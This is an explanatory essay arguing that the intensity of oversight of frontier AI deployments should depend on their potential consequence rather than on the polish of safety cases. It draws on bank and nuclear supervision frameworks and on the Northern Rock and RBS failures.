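# Setting the Depth of AI Oversight by Consequence of Deployment, Not Quality of Documentation

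## Background on oversight, intensity and safety cases

AI oversight means checking whether AI systems are safe enough to use and whether the companies that make them manage the risks properly. Government agencies and outside auditors do this work, and AI companies also review their own systems. None of them has enough people to examine every system closely. They have to examine a few closely and the rest lightly, so they need a rule for choosing which systems get the closer examination.

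Suppose two developers, A and B, each deploy an AI model. The models are identical, though the overseer does not know it, and so are the safeguards and the number and kind of users. Rival companies do not normally release identical models, but the example holds the model fixed so that only the paperwork differs. Developer A sends the overseer a polished 300-page document on why the system is safe, with a reference for every claim, and Developer B sends 20 plain pages. The overseer has enough staff to examine only one deployment in depth.

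A's model and B's model would hurt the same number of people if their safeguards failed. Many people would still pick B, since thin paperwork can be a sign of thin safety work, but A may just have better writers. The dispute is over whether document quality should count at all in this choice and, if not, what should.

### Developers, deployments and safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a "frontier AI developer" as an organisation that designs and trains a complete frontier system, meaning a general-purpose system at least about as capable as the most advanced in existence. A company that builds a product on someone else's model does not qualify. They define deployment as making a system available to some group of users or using it for practical tasks. A public deployment makes the system available to people outside the company, either as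 a download or through a service that runs on the developer's computers. In an internal deployment, the developer itself uses the system, for instance to write code or help with research on the next model. Outsiders may never hear of an internal deployment, and Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, gives this as one reason for having officials who can see non-public information.

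The consequence of a deployment is the harm it could cause if its safeguards failed, regardless of how likely that failure is. Financial supervisors call the damage that a firm's failure would do its impact. Probability is the judged chance that the safeguards, or the firm, will fail. A model that helps millions of strangers with laboratory work can have a high consequence and a low probability of failure, and most of the disagreement about oversight concerns deployments like this.

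A safety case is a reasoned explanation of why a system is safe enough for a stated use, together with the evidence behind each step. Buhl and colleagues divide it into four parts: the objective the system must meet, the argument that it meets the objective, the evidence for the argument, and the scope within which all of this holds. They sketch an example for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. As evidence, the developer supplies test results, a record of how experts chose the capabilities to test for, a report from outside specialists who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after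 release. The scope includes an expiry condition, which requires the developer to prepare a new case once improvements in prompting, surrounding software or further training use up a safety margin. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be good enough for a real system.

Usually, the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and then a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, decides whether to accept it. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless they find the argument convincing.

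Developers also publish system cards, which are reports released with a model that describe what it can do, which tests the developer ran and what safeguards are in place. Much of this evidence could go directly into a safety case. But the developer does not have to use it to argue that the model is safe enough, so a reader can finish a long and informative system card without learning why the developer thought the results were acceptable.

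Documentation quality means how clear, complete and persuasive these documents are. Good documentation and safe systems often go together, because a team that understands its system can usually explain it. But an unsafe system can also be well documented, which is why critics of safety cases have long complained of false assurance.

### Supervision and the parts of oversight intensity

Supervision is oversight by officials who may demand non-public information and decide what to examine and require. In describing how the US central bank supervises large financial companies, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues distinguish supervision from regulation, which means writing the rules that firms operate under. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level and look at new products before launch. Wills, who argues for supervising frontier AI developers in a similar way,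 adds sitting in on company meetings to this list. An official with this much discretion cannot avoid the problem of A and B, since nobody has specified in advance what to examine.

Oversight intensity is how deeply an overseer examines a company. It has four parts: the people assigned, how often they review the company, their access to its systems and staff, and how much they test for themselves instead of reading the company's test results. An overseer can raise one part while lowering another. Banking and nuclear power give good examples.

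The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sorts the banking organisations it supervises into tiers, mostly by size, and those in the same tier receive the same minimum scrutiny. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* reports that at the end of 2025 the top tier held eight banks with $16.7 trillion in assets, an average of about $2.1 trillion each. The bottom tier held 3,316 community banking organisations with $3.1 trillion in total, an average of less than $1 billion each. One aim of the top-tier programme is to reduce the impact that a bank's failure would have on the wider economy (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the programme addresses the size of the damage as well as its likelihood.

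Each of the eight has its own Dedicated Supervisory Team. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) (LISCC is the programme's former name), a team has a lead, usually two deputies, and members who maintain detailed knowledge of that bank's strategy, risks and management. Specialists in subjects such as capital and liquidity work across several banks and join the team for particular examinations. The work follows a yearly cycle of planning, examining and rating. Between examinations, staff monitor the bank by meeting its managers, analysing its internal data and reading its auditors' findings.

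The manual also describes how examinations become shallower. When the Federal Reserve has to examine a bank quickly, it narrows the questions, sends perhaps three to five examiners, and may limit or drop transaction testing, in which examiners check a sample of the bank's transactions themselves. Similarly, after a bank has fixed a problem, supervisors avoid rechecking the fix if the bank's internal audit department has confirmed it and they have judged that department to be effective. A team still visits the bank, but it does less independent testing, the part of oversight intensity that depends least on trusting the bank.

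The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Every plant has at least two of these resident inspectors, and in 2022 the agency had about 150, including those at fuel factories and construction sites. On a normal day, a resident inspector may visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch a repair or a test of important equipment, and talk to workers who have safety concerns. The NRC wants inspectors to verify the plant's performance independently, so it discourages them from socializing with plant employees and doesn't let them stay at one plant for more than seven years.

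In March 2026 the commissioners voted to scale back this oversight. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total reduction in baseline inspection hours, the minimum that every plant receives, at 38%, including some related changes. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* puts the earlier baseline at about 2,000 hours per site each year, so a typical site might now get about 1,240. The NRC (2026) is keeping at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, so measuring intensity by the number of resident inspectors would show no change.

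The reductions fall on the other parts. The NRC is moving one 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years, or about 58 hours a year. Inspectors will do some inspections remotely where documents and interviews are enough. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the agency will stop leading certain security drills by 2028 and will instead observe while the plants run them. This last change may matter more than its share of the hours suggests, because the NRC will be watching companies test themselves rather than testing them directly.

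For an AI developer, the equivalent of a deep look would be a few people who know the developer well and review it without waiting for the next product launch. They would have access to its internal models, usage logs and staff, and the overseer would repeat the important safety tests itself. Reading documents adds little depth by comparison. An overseer could spend a month on developer A's 300 pages and an afternoon on developer B's 20 without testing either model.

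### Depth, requirements and permission

Oversight involves at least three decisions: how deeply to investigate, what the developer must do, and whether the deployment may go ahead. People often treat these as one when they call oversight "strict" or "light".

Banking supervision keeps the first two separate. The Federal Reserve decides how deeply to look at a bank when it assigns a team and plans a year of examinations. If the examiners then find a serious deficiency, they issue a separate notice, called a matter requiring attention, that describes the problem and what the bank must achieve to resolve it. The recent nuclear changes show the same separation. The NRC is reducing inspection hours, but plant operators must still correct every breach of the rules.

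Permission to deploy is also separate from the depth of oversight. Wills proposes that AI supervisors should be able to delay a deployment or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. An overseer with these powers might examine a system for months, find nothing wrong and approve it without conditions. It might also refuse permission after a brief review if the developer's own tests clearly show a dangerous result.

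A safety case mainly informs the decision about whether to permit a system. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as a way to inform "go/no go" decisions, and an overseer probably could not make such a decision well without some argument of this sort. The overseer has good reason to refuse permission if the developer cannot explain why the system is safe enough, and to grant it if the explanation holds up under examination. The safety case can also help an overseer decide where to look, because it shows which claims the argument depends on most. If the whole argument depends on one test of whether the model can help make a weapon, the overseer should repeat that test.

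This doesn't mean that a good safety case should reduce how closely the overseer examines the system. The overseer does so partly to find out whether the safety case is true, and has to choose how deeply to examine the system before knowing the answer. In the example, A's 300 pages might well justify permission to deploy, but the overseer learns whether they do by checking them, and a lighter check gives less reason to trust the permission.

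### The three candidate rules

**Depth by documentation.** Under this rule, the overseer looks less deeply at developers whose documents are more convincing, so B gets a close examination and A gets a light one. This saves staff time and gives companies a reason to do safety work and document it properly. Wills sees a related benefit in supervision generally, since companies that share information openly and respond to concerns can expect lighter supervision. It is better to reward openness than polish, but an overseer who sees mostly documents may have trouble telling them apart.

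Bank supervisors have recently faced the reverse problem, in which examiners make too much of poor paperwork. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that in October 2025 it directed examiners to concentrate on serious threats to a bank's soundness and give less priority to procedural or documentation shortcomings. If poor paperwork is only weak evidence that a bank is in danger, good paperwork presumably does little to show that it is safe.

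**Depth by consequence.** The overseer estimates how much harm the deployment could do if the safety case were wrong, and uses that estimate to set a floor, a minimum depth of scrutiny that good documents cannot lower. A and B get the same floor because they have the same model, safeguards and users. If A were serving fifty million people and B a few hundred, A would get the deeper examination despite its better paperwork. The obvious objection is that a careful developer with a large deployment gets no lighter scrutiny for being careful. The possible harm is also hard to estimate for a system that people can use in open-ended ways.

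**Depth by consequence and probability together.** The usual way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm:

expected harm = probability of failure × harm if it fails

Suppose one deployment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $10 million. Both have an expected harm of $1 million, so a rule based on expected harm would give them equal attention, while one based on consequence alone would give the first far more. Financial supervisors have built scoring systems that combine probability and consequence, though not all of them simply multiply the two.

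This rule's advantage over the other two is that it uses more information, but it depends on a reliable estimate of the probability of failure. Weaver argues that better performance by nuclear plants justifies less inspection, based partly on a fall in unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2000. A new AI model has no such record. The overseer may have little evidence beyond the developer's own safety case, and the quality of the documentation would then still affect the decision. If a persuasive document leads the overseer to estimate the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10, the estimate of expected harm will be a hundred times too low.

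An overseer can also set a minimum level of scrutiny based on consequence and let probability only add to it. A worrying test result would then bring more scrutiny, but a reassuring document would not reduce it below the minimum. The resident inspectors work a little like this. A plant with a good record can expect less inspection overall, but it keeps its two inspectors.

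## How financial supervisors combine impact and probability

Financial supervisors have had written rules for combining impact and probability since about 2000. Before that, how closely they examined a firm depended largely on habit. When the UK merged its financial regulators into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), supervisors were visiting a small building society (a customer-owned savings and mortgage lender) every six months and a large insurance company every three years. The schedules differed because the two kinds of firm had had different regulators, not because anyone had decided that the building society mattered more.

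For *The Development of Risk Based Regulation in Financial Services*, Black (2004) interviewed senior officials in Canada, the UK and Australia about their agencies' new risk-based frameworks. She did not interview the firms, so her account gives the agencies' view of their own work. Failures prompted the new frameworks in all three countries. Canada had a series of them in the 1990s, ending with the collapse of a large life insurer. In the UK, the bank Barings failed in 1995. The Bank of England supervised banks at the time, and one official told Black that it could not have said how risky it thought Barings was.

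The Australian general insurer HIH still had a single-A credit rating when it collapsed in March 2001 with a shortfall of about A$5.5 billion. At the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the division for large and complex groups assumed that such firms had well-documented internal controls and could raise more capital if they needed it, so it supervised them mostly through consultation and from its own offices. A royal commission later found that APRA had missed every opportunity in 2000 and 2001 to act on the signs that HIH was heading for insolvency.

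Officials also wanted to be able to justify leaving a firm alone. No agency can prevent every failure, but politicians tend to forget this after a firm fails. With a formal method for ranking firms, an agency could at least explain why it had spent its time on one firm rather than another.

### Canada: probability alone

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its framework in 1999. As Black describes it, supervisors first divided a firm into its significant activities, such as commercial lending. For each activity, they rated the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, and separately rated how well the firm managed it. They then used a grid to combine the two ratings into a net risk. Net risk was moderate both for a high-risk activity with strong management and for a low-risk activity with weak management.

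The supervisor then combined the activities, weighting each by its importance to the firm, and considered the result alongside the firm's capital and earnings to give the whole firm one rating. That rating pointed to one of five stages of intervention. At the lowest stage, OSFI continued routine monitoring, and at the highest it could take control of the firm's assets. By March 2003, OSFI had rated 204 institutions, more than 75% of them as low or moderate risk and 1.5% as high risk.

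None of this measured impact. OSFI's officials argued that treating firms very differently by impact would discriminate against the customers of smaller firms, who deserved the same protection as anyone else. That argument is reasonable if a supervisor's only job is to protect a firm's own customers, but it is harder to defend if a large bank's failure also hurts people who never dealt with it.

In practice, an institution's size affected its supervision through staffing. A conglomerate had its own manager, usually with four or five people to help, while another manager might be responsible for six to eight small institutions.

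### The UK: impact first

The FSA had more than 10,000 firms to supervise and 2,165 staff for all its work. Its framework, ARROW, started with impact. Staff used simple quantities, such as total assets and deposits for a bank or annual turnover for a firm selling financial products, to estimate the damage that a firm's failure or misconduct could do. They then put the firm in one of four impact bands. Black reports that over 80% of firms were in the lowest band and 1% in the highest.

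A firm's band largely determined how the FSA dealt with it. A high-impact firm had its own contacts at the FSA and what the FSA called a "close and continuous" relationship, while a low-impact firm dealt with a call centre. The FSA did no individual risk assessments of low-impact firms. It sampled their financial returns and visited them only when studying a particular problem across many firms, such as the sale of a risky product. At first it also mostly gave up enforcement against them, until it realised that they would start to see themselves as unregulated.

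For all the other firms, supervisors also scored probability across 45 risk elements, from the firm's strategy to its treatment of customers. Software grouped the scores and gave each group the highest score in it, so that averaging could not hide a bad score. If a supervisor entered "don't know" for any element, the group's score defaulted to medium-high, so a firm gained little when its supervisor lacked information.

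Black summarises ARROW as impact multiplied by probability, but the measurement was rougher than this suggests. Officials drew the lines between the bands partly by checking whether particular firms fell where they thought those firms belonged. They also rated credit unions as higher impact than the figures justified, because the FSA already expected to spend a lot of time introducing them to regulation.

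Using one scale for every kind of firm may have changed where the FSA assigned its staff. One official told Black that the FSA had been fiddling around with small banks while leaving alone large insurers in much worse shape. By one estimate, the FSA cut its banking supervision staff by 30–40% and added a similar number to insurance, although officials disagreed about whether ARROW was the cause.

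Supervisors were supposed to limit their time on a firm they judged to be low-risk, even if its impact was medium or high. The FSA was using a later version of ARROW when the banks Northern Rock and RBS got into trouble in 2007 and 2008.

### Australia: a formula for attention

APRA borrowed its method of assessing risk mainly from Canada and the idea of scoring impact mainly from the UK, and combined the two in an explicit formula. It used the resulting Probability and Impact Rating System (PAIRS) from 2002 to 2020. APRA's *Probability and Impact Rating System* (2018) explains a late version step by step.

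Supervisors gave scores from 0 (best) to 4 (worst). For six types of risk, including credit, liquidity and operational risk, they scored the inherent risk and the firm's controls separately and took the simple average as the net risk. A bank with risky lending (3) and good controls (1) would have a net credit risk of 2. The board, the management and risk governance each got a single score. Supervisors weighted these nine scores by their importance to the firm's business and combined them into one figure for overall net risk.

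A second figure covered capital support, the money available to absorb losses that the controls failed to prevent. For most firms, half of it depended on current capital, a quarter on earnings and a quarter on access to new capital. Net risk and capital support together produced an overall score for the risk of failure, again from 0 to 4. APRA then raised this score to the fourth power:

probability index = (overall score)⁴

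Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give indexes of 1, 16, 81 and 256. APRA explains that this roughly matches the records of credit rating agencies, in which the chance of default climbs steeply as ratings get worse. Officials told Black that a more important reason was that supervisors tend to underestimate risks. One official said that if 16 of a firm's 18 risk elements looked low, a supervisor would wrongly conclude that the firm was fine. The steep curve was meant to keep supervisors from overlooking the bad scores.

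APRA based the impact index on the firm's liabilities, then raised it for insurers with a large share of certain specialised products, which customers might struggle to replace, and lowered it for branches of foreign banks, which hold no retail deposits. In 2004 the index had depended on assets alone, unless senior managers overrode it. The collapse of HIH had already shown that such a measure can miss some of the harm a failure causes. HIH insured more than half of Australia's builders, and Black notes that their work had to stop when it collapsed.

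The last step combined the two indices into a Supervisory Attention Index, which APRA used to help plan how to divide its staff:

attention = √(probability index × impact index)

Taking the square root doesn't change the order in which firms rank, so the result is the same ranking as multiplying probability by impact. It does shrink the gaps. If one firm's product is 100 times another's, it gets 10 times the attention. And because the probability index is already a fourth power, the formula simplifies to:

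attention = (overall score)² × √(impact index)

APRA published a grid of the results, which looks like this with the overall scores written in:

| Impact index | Score 1 | Score 1.5 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22 | 50 | 89 | 201 | 358 |
| 225 (extreme) | 15 | 34 | 60 | 135 | 240 |
| 22.5 (high) | 5 | 11 | 19 | 43 | 76 |
| 2.25 (medium) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
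| 0.25 (low) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

A firm with an impact index of 225 and an overall score of 2 has a probability index of 16, so the attention it receives is the square root of 16 × 225, or 60. If its score were 1, its probability index would be 1 and its attention would fall to 15, a quarter of the previous level. Its impact would have to rise sixteenfold, to 3,600, to bring attention back to 60, but the largest impact in the grid is 500. A firm with an impact of 500 and a score of 1 receives 22, slightly less than the 24 for a medium-impact firm with the worst possible score, even though the medium-impact firm's impact is less than a two-hundredth as large.

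APRA described probability and impact as roughly equal in importance, which is fair across all the firms it supervised. Moving from the smallest impact in the grid to the largest multiplies attention by about 45, and moving from a probability score of 1 to a score of 4 multiplies it by 16. But a firm's size usually changes slowly, while its score can change at any review. Doubling a firm's impact raises its attention by 41%, and doubling its score raises it by 300%. From year to year, the attention a particular firm gets will therefore depend mostly on how supervisors assess it.

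APRA wanted a curve that would stop its staff from being complacent about weak firms, but the fourth power also makes attention fall sharply when a firm improves modestly. If the firm in the example improves from 2 to 1.5, its attention index falls from 60 to 34. APRA's published table gives a probability index of 1 to every score of 1 or below, so an extreme-impact firm would keep an attention index of at least 15 however good it looked.

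A firm could not normally halve its overall score through better controls alone, because inherent risk and capital also count. In a simplified example, a firm with an impact of 225 scores 2 on each of inherent risk, controls and capital support, and net risk and capital support have equal weight. If the supervisor improves the control score to 1, net risk falls to 1.5, the overall score to 1.75 and attention from 60 to 46. Even a perfect control score would reduce attention only to 34.

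According to Black, supervisors judging a firm's controls looked at what documentation the firm had of its risk policies and whether it followed them. Good documentation could therefore somewhat reduce the attention a firm received, but it was one input among many, and supervisors were supposed to check that it described what the firm actually did.

### From attention to action

The attention index was a guide to how much staff time a firm needed. A companion system, SOARS, determined how supervisors should treat it. APRA's *Supervisory Oversight and Response System* (2017) lists four stances:

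- **Normal:** supervisors hold regular reviews and analyse the firm's data.
- **Oversight:** they review the firm more often, collect more detailed data and may ask outside experts to investigate.
- **Mandated Improvement:** APRA requires a plan to fix the problems and may restrict the firm's business.
- **Restructure:** APRA may replace managers, merge the firm with another or close it.

The supervisory stances combine two things: how closely the supervisor examines a firm and what the firm is required to do. The Oversight stance mostly means closer scrutiny, while the two tougher stances consist largely of orders to the firm.

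Supervisors looked up a firm's stance on a grid of impact and probability ratings. In the version Black reproduces, a change in impact rating moves a firm by at most one stance, while a change in probability rating can move it through all four. For example, at the second-lowest probability rating, an extreme-impact firm is in Oversight and a low-impact firm is in Normal, but at the lowest rating both are in Normal.

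APRA knew that its staff might choose the stance they wanted and then set the scores to produce it. A panel that included risk specialists reviewed the probability rating of every high- and extreme-impact firm, and only APRA's governing board could override a rating that led to one of the two toughest stances. APRA also compared its ratings with those of credit rating agencies, but it investigated a difference only when the agency's view was worse than its own. One official told Black that looking more closely at a firm that turns out to be sound takes few resources, whereas wrongly deciding that a firm is sound is very hard on customers.

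### Ireland: a minimum that good ratings could not lower

The Central Bank of Ireland introduced its PRISM system in 2011, after the financial crisis. PRISM also scored both impact and probability, but impact alone determined the minimum amount of supervision. The figures below come from the bank's *PRISM Explained* (2016).

| Impact category | Firms | Supervisors per firm | Planned engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
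| High | About 20 | 2 to 4, or 8 for an "ultra-high" group | An inspection visit every quarter |
| Medium-high | About 80 | 0.5 to 1 | A risk assessment every two to four years |
| Medium-low | About 370 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Assessment visits to about 10% of firms each year |
| Low | About 9,000 | No individual allocation | Checks of financial returns, and visits on particular themes |

A high-impact firm thus had at least 10 times as many supervisors as a medium-low-impact one before anyone had assessed how well either was run. The Central Bank wrote that the popular view of a large firm as profitable, with a capable board, "will not lead to us ceasing to allocate significant resources to understanding it".

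The rules for changing a firm's category were similarly one-sided. Software calculated impact from the firm's regular returns, so a bank that bought a large part of another bank's business could move up a category automatically. The Central Bank of Ireland also let staff use their own judgement to raise a firm's category, but not to lower it. A firm could not appeal its category and could move down only by shrinking.

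Supervisors assessed probability afterwards, using their visits and meetings to rate a firm on several kinds of risk, such as governance and credit risk. If they rated any of these medium-high or high, they had to open a programme to reduce it, with specific actions and a deadline. The firm might have to raise more capital or stop an activity. This work was in addition to the minimum supervision, so a firm with good ratings avoided it but still had its quarterly visits.

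The drawback of this approach is that time spent supervising a well-run large firm is not available for a badly run small one. Under PRISM, which it has since replaced, the Central Bank of Ireland accepted that low-impact firms might fail more often. It also said it would not move staff away from its most important firms whenever a small one failed, even though it expected criticism from politicians and the media.

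### Australia's second attempt

APRA moved part of the way towards the Irish approach in 2020, when it replaced PAIRS and SOARS with the Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) model. Its stated reasons were misconduct at a growing number of financial firms and newer risks such as cyberattacks, which it wanted to score explicitly. It did not cite the attention formula, but the new model also gives impact a different role.

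APRA's *Industry Supervision Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) describes three steps. APRA first assigns each firm to one of four tiers according to the harm that its failure, imprudence or disruption could do to Australia, considering the firm's size, its complexity, its links to other firms and how easily others could take over its services. The tier sets the depth of the risk assessment. APRA then uses the results to place the firm in one of five stages, which determine how intensively APRA supervises the firm and whether it considers enforcement.

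APRA therefore uses impact to decide how hard to look for problems, then chooses its response based on what it finds. The old attention index combined both in a single number. A large bank with good results can still end up in the routine stage, where APRA does not commit to anything as definite as a quarterly visit. As APRA describes the model, though, good results this year should not make next year's risk assessment shallower. According to APRA's *Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) Model*, the agency assesses every firm it regulates this way.

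Trainers teach supervisors a similar order of work. Toronto Centre's *The Development and Use of Risk Based Assessment Frameworks* (2019), a guide for supervisors building their own systems, calls sorting firms by impact an essential first step. Supervisors should do this before they fill in a matrix with a firm's main activities down the side and its risks and controls across the top. The guide also warns about managers who admit that they lend to risky borrowers but stress how well they control the risk. Supervisors should ignore the controls until they have identified and rated the inherent risks, because a firm's assurances about its controls can make the underlying business look safer than it is.

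### The EU's 2026 principles

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the supervision of EU securities markets and supervises some firms itself. Its non-binding *Principles on risk-based supervision*, published in January 2026, recommend that supervisors score the probability and impact of each risk and combine the two, usually by multiplying them. Supervisors can then sort the combined scores into bands and show them on a matrix.

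For an individual firm, impact depends on factors such as its size, complexity and connections to other markets. Probability depends on its governance, internal controls, past incidents and complaints. Incidents and complaints are evidence of what has gone wrong, but supervisors learn about governance and controls partly from the firm's own description. For new risks with little history, ESMA tells supervisors to rely on expert judgement.

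ESMA warns that the resulting numbers can suggest a precision that supervisors cannot usually achieve, and that nobody should apply a model mechanically. It also wants supervisors to assess every part of the market periodically, including the smaller firms. This protects firms and markets from complete neglect, but it does not guarantee that supervisors will examine those with the greatest impact in depth.

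### Product, matrix and floor designs

These systems use three basic designs. In a **product** design, the supervisor multiplies impact by probability, so any fall in the probability score reduces attention. In a **matrix** design, the supervisor sorts impact and probability into bands and looks up the level of attention on a grid. A small improvement affects the result only if it moves the firm into a lower band, and whoever draws the grid can assign any level of attention to any cell. In a **floor** design, impact sets a minimum level of attention, and probability can only add to it.

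| System | What impact does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| OSFI's framework (1999) | Nothing formally | Matrix of inherent risk and controls |
| ARROW (UK, early 2000s) | Sorts firms into bands, then counts towards the risk score | Product, after an initial sort by impact |
| PAIRS attention index (2002–2020) | Multiplies the probability index | Product, with a square root |
| SOARS (2002–2020) | Moves a firm by up to one stance | Matrix |
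| PRISM (Ireland, from 2011) | Sets minimum staff and engagement | Floor |
| SRI (Australia, from 2020) | Sets the depth of the risk assessment | Close to a floor for assessment, with stages for the response |
| ESMA's principles (2026) | Usually multiplies probability | Product, which supervisors may show as a matrix |

The systems differ most clearly when a large firm starts to look safer. Suppose an extreme-impact firm's overall score improves from 2 to 1. Under the PAIRS formula, its attention index falls from 60 to 15. On the SOARS grid, it drops two stances, from Mandated Improvement to Normal. A high-impact firm under PRISM that improved similarly would probably have fewer problems to fix, but it would keep its two to four supervisors and be inspected again the next quarter.

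A matrix can also set a floor on supervision for high-impact firms. APRA assigned "Normal" to firms with extreme impact and a low probability of failure. If it had assigned "Oversight" instead, it would have monitored its largest firms more closely no matter how well they scored.

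## Lighter supervision for banks that looked well run

The FSA put both Northern Rock and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in its high-impact category, so under ARROW each had its own supervisors and a "close and continuous" relationship with them. In practice, that could mean very little contact if a bank seemed well run. Northern Rock needed emergency funding in September 2007, and RBS in October 2008. The FSA investigated its own supervision after each failure. It mainly blamed staff for not following its method at Northern Rock, but found that the method itself was at fault at RBS.

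### Northern Rock

By 2007 Northern Rock was the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender, according to US Embassy London's *Cablegate* (2008), a leaked diplomatic cable. Banks usually fund much of their mortgage lending with customers' savings, but Northern Rock had grown quickly by borrowing from other financial institutions, often for short periods, and by packaging its mortgages and selling them to investors. A bank funded this way has to keep borrowing to repay its earlier loans as they fall due. If lenders pull back, it can run out of cash even if its own borrowers keep paying their mortgages.

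Lenders reduced their lending in August 2007. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for support, and the next day long queues formed outside some branches. The House of Commons' *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* describes this as the first UK bank run since Victorian times. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

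The FSA's internal auditors then looked at how the agency had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to 9 August 2007. The important decision came in February 2006, when the FSA carried out a full risk review of the bank. The supervisory team proposed holding the next review in two years. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that FSA managers chose three years instead. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* describes this as the lightest regime the bank could have had.

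The longer interval probably made no difference by itself, because even with a two-year interval the next full review would have come in February 2008, five months after the run. Only yearly reviews, which the auditors later recommended for high-impact firms, would have brought the supervisors back before the run.

Supervision between full reviews mattered more, and Northern Rock received very little of it. Moore (2008) reports in *The blame game* that the FSA held eight close-and-continuous meetings with the bank in those 31 months: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the seven took place on a single day and two were phone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings. Moore does not make clear whether that figure covers the whole period or only the part in 2007, but either way those banks averaged at least five times as many. Northern Rock was also the only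 high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, the FSA's plan for dealing with problems it had found at a firm.

The auditors could not establish what the meetings had covered. They found agendas for five and a typed record of only part of one. They also concluded that the team did not fully understand what close and continuous supervision meant. The team was supposed to keep reassessing the bank's risks as new issues came up. But as the business became riskier in 2006 and 2007, nobody entered those risks in the FSA's database, where more senior staff might have noticed them. The FSA had no trigger for reconsidering how much scrutiny the bank needed. Because supervisors had judged the bank favourably in early 2006, they had little contact with it and few chances to find out that their judgement was out of date.

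The CFO reports that the information supervisors gave the risk panel for the 2006 decision met the FSA's own requirements. Those requirements did not include serious financial analysis, so the supervisors supplied none. The auditors thought such an analysis might have drawn attention to Northern Rock's ambitious growth targets, thin margins and dependence on market funding, especially alongside figures for similar banks.

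The supervisors may also have lacked the background to ask for it. Until June 2006, a department that mainly dealt with insurance groups was responsible for the bank. A team whose only other major firm was an insurer then took over. Northern Rock did not join other banks under one department until February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it in turn, and none met its senior managers during the period. They were busy with takeovers of other banks, and the department that oversaw big banks had lost 20 staff in four years.

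According to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), its auditors supported the risk-based framework and found that the problem was mainly how staff had applied it. They placed Northern Rock at the extreme end of the firms they reviewed, and said its treatment did not reflect how the agency generally supervised high-impact firms. Executives from several leading UK banks disagreed when they met American diplomats that month. They blamed the system, because the FSA had not moved Northern Rock up its risk scale as the bank's mortgage lending grew. The cable reporting this confuses "high impact" with "high risk", but the bankers had a point. Although the missing records were a fault of execution, the rules were also at fault because they let a panel decide how closely to watch a bank without seeing a financial analysis of it, and included no trigger for a second look.

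### A minimum for high-impact firms

In March 2008 the FSA said it still supported its general philosophy, but its reforms gave less weight to a reassuring view of a firm. High-impact firms would get special attention "regardless of probability of failure". Varma (2008) quotes this phrase in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision* and objects to it because he thinks impact and probability should guide supervisors jointly. Each high-impact firm would also have a minimum number of supervisors. A new group of specialists would regularly check that staff were following procedures, and the FSA planned to recruit about 100 more people.

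Compliance Monitor's *Enhanced supervision now business as usual* reports that the reforms would also put high-impact firms on a "compulsory and irreducible" schedule of contact. Supervisors would meet a firm's senior managers once a year to discuss its business and strategy, and its external auditors once a year, with board reports and other internal documents to support the discussion.

This is a floor in the sense used here, though not a high one. Two meetings a year is fewer than Northern Rock's average of about three. But most of those meetings took place close together in 2007, and a yearly schedule would have required supervisors to discuss strategy with the bank's managers in 2005 and 2006, while there was still time to change it. Meetings and documents also leave supervisors dependent on what the bank chooses to present, unless the extra staff use them as a starting point for their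 own analysis.

### RBS and the regulatory dividend

RBS was a much larger failure. The government put £45.5 billion into the bank to keep it from collapsing, and by December 2011 that stake was worth about £20 billion. The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) blames the bank's managers and board first, then international bank capital rules, then the FSA's own approach to supervision.

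As part of that approach, the FSA offered a "regulatory dividend" of less intensive supervision to firms that could demonstrate effective controls and that cooperated with it. The offer was attractive for the same reasons as setting the depth of AI oversight by the quality of documentation. In 2011 the FSA called the concept flawed, partly because it should have required that degree of cooperation from every firm anyway.

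Effective controls, the other half of the bargain, were hard to verify. A bank can show a supervisor that it has a risk committee, a reporting line and an approval procedure, but it is much harder to show that the people involved make good decisions. The FSA found that its staff had relied too much on assessing whether banks had the right decision-making processes, and had not done enough to challenge the resulting judgements.

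The purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO is the clearest example. In April 2007, RBS told the FSA that it intended to lead a bid, which became the largest cross-border takeover up to that time. That month, ABN AMRO gave RBS "two lever arch folders and a CD" to examine. RBS tried to get more non-public information but mostly failed. It went ahead anyway and paid mainly with borrowed money, most of it short-term.

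RBS had handled the decision properly by the usual tests of governance. The board discussed the deal many times, knew how little information it had, and took professional advice on whether it had considered the proposal properly. The FSA's enforcement lawyers found no failure in the formal process. But a separate team reviewing the same events concluded that the board's decision-making was defective, because directors had not been sensitive enough to how much a bank depends on the confidence of its customers and lenders. Both findings can be right. A supervisor who checked only whether RBS had followed a process would have found little to object to.

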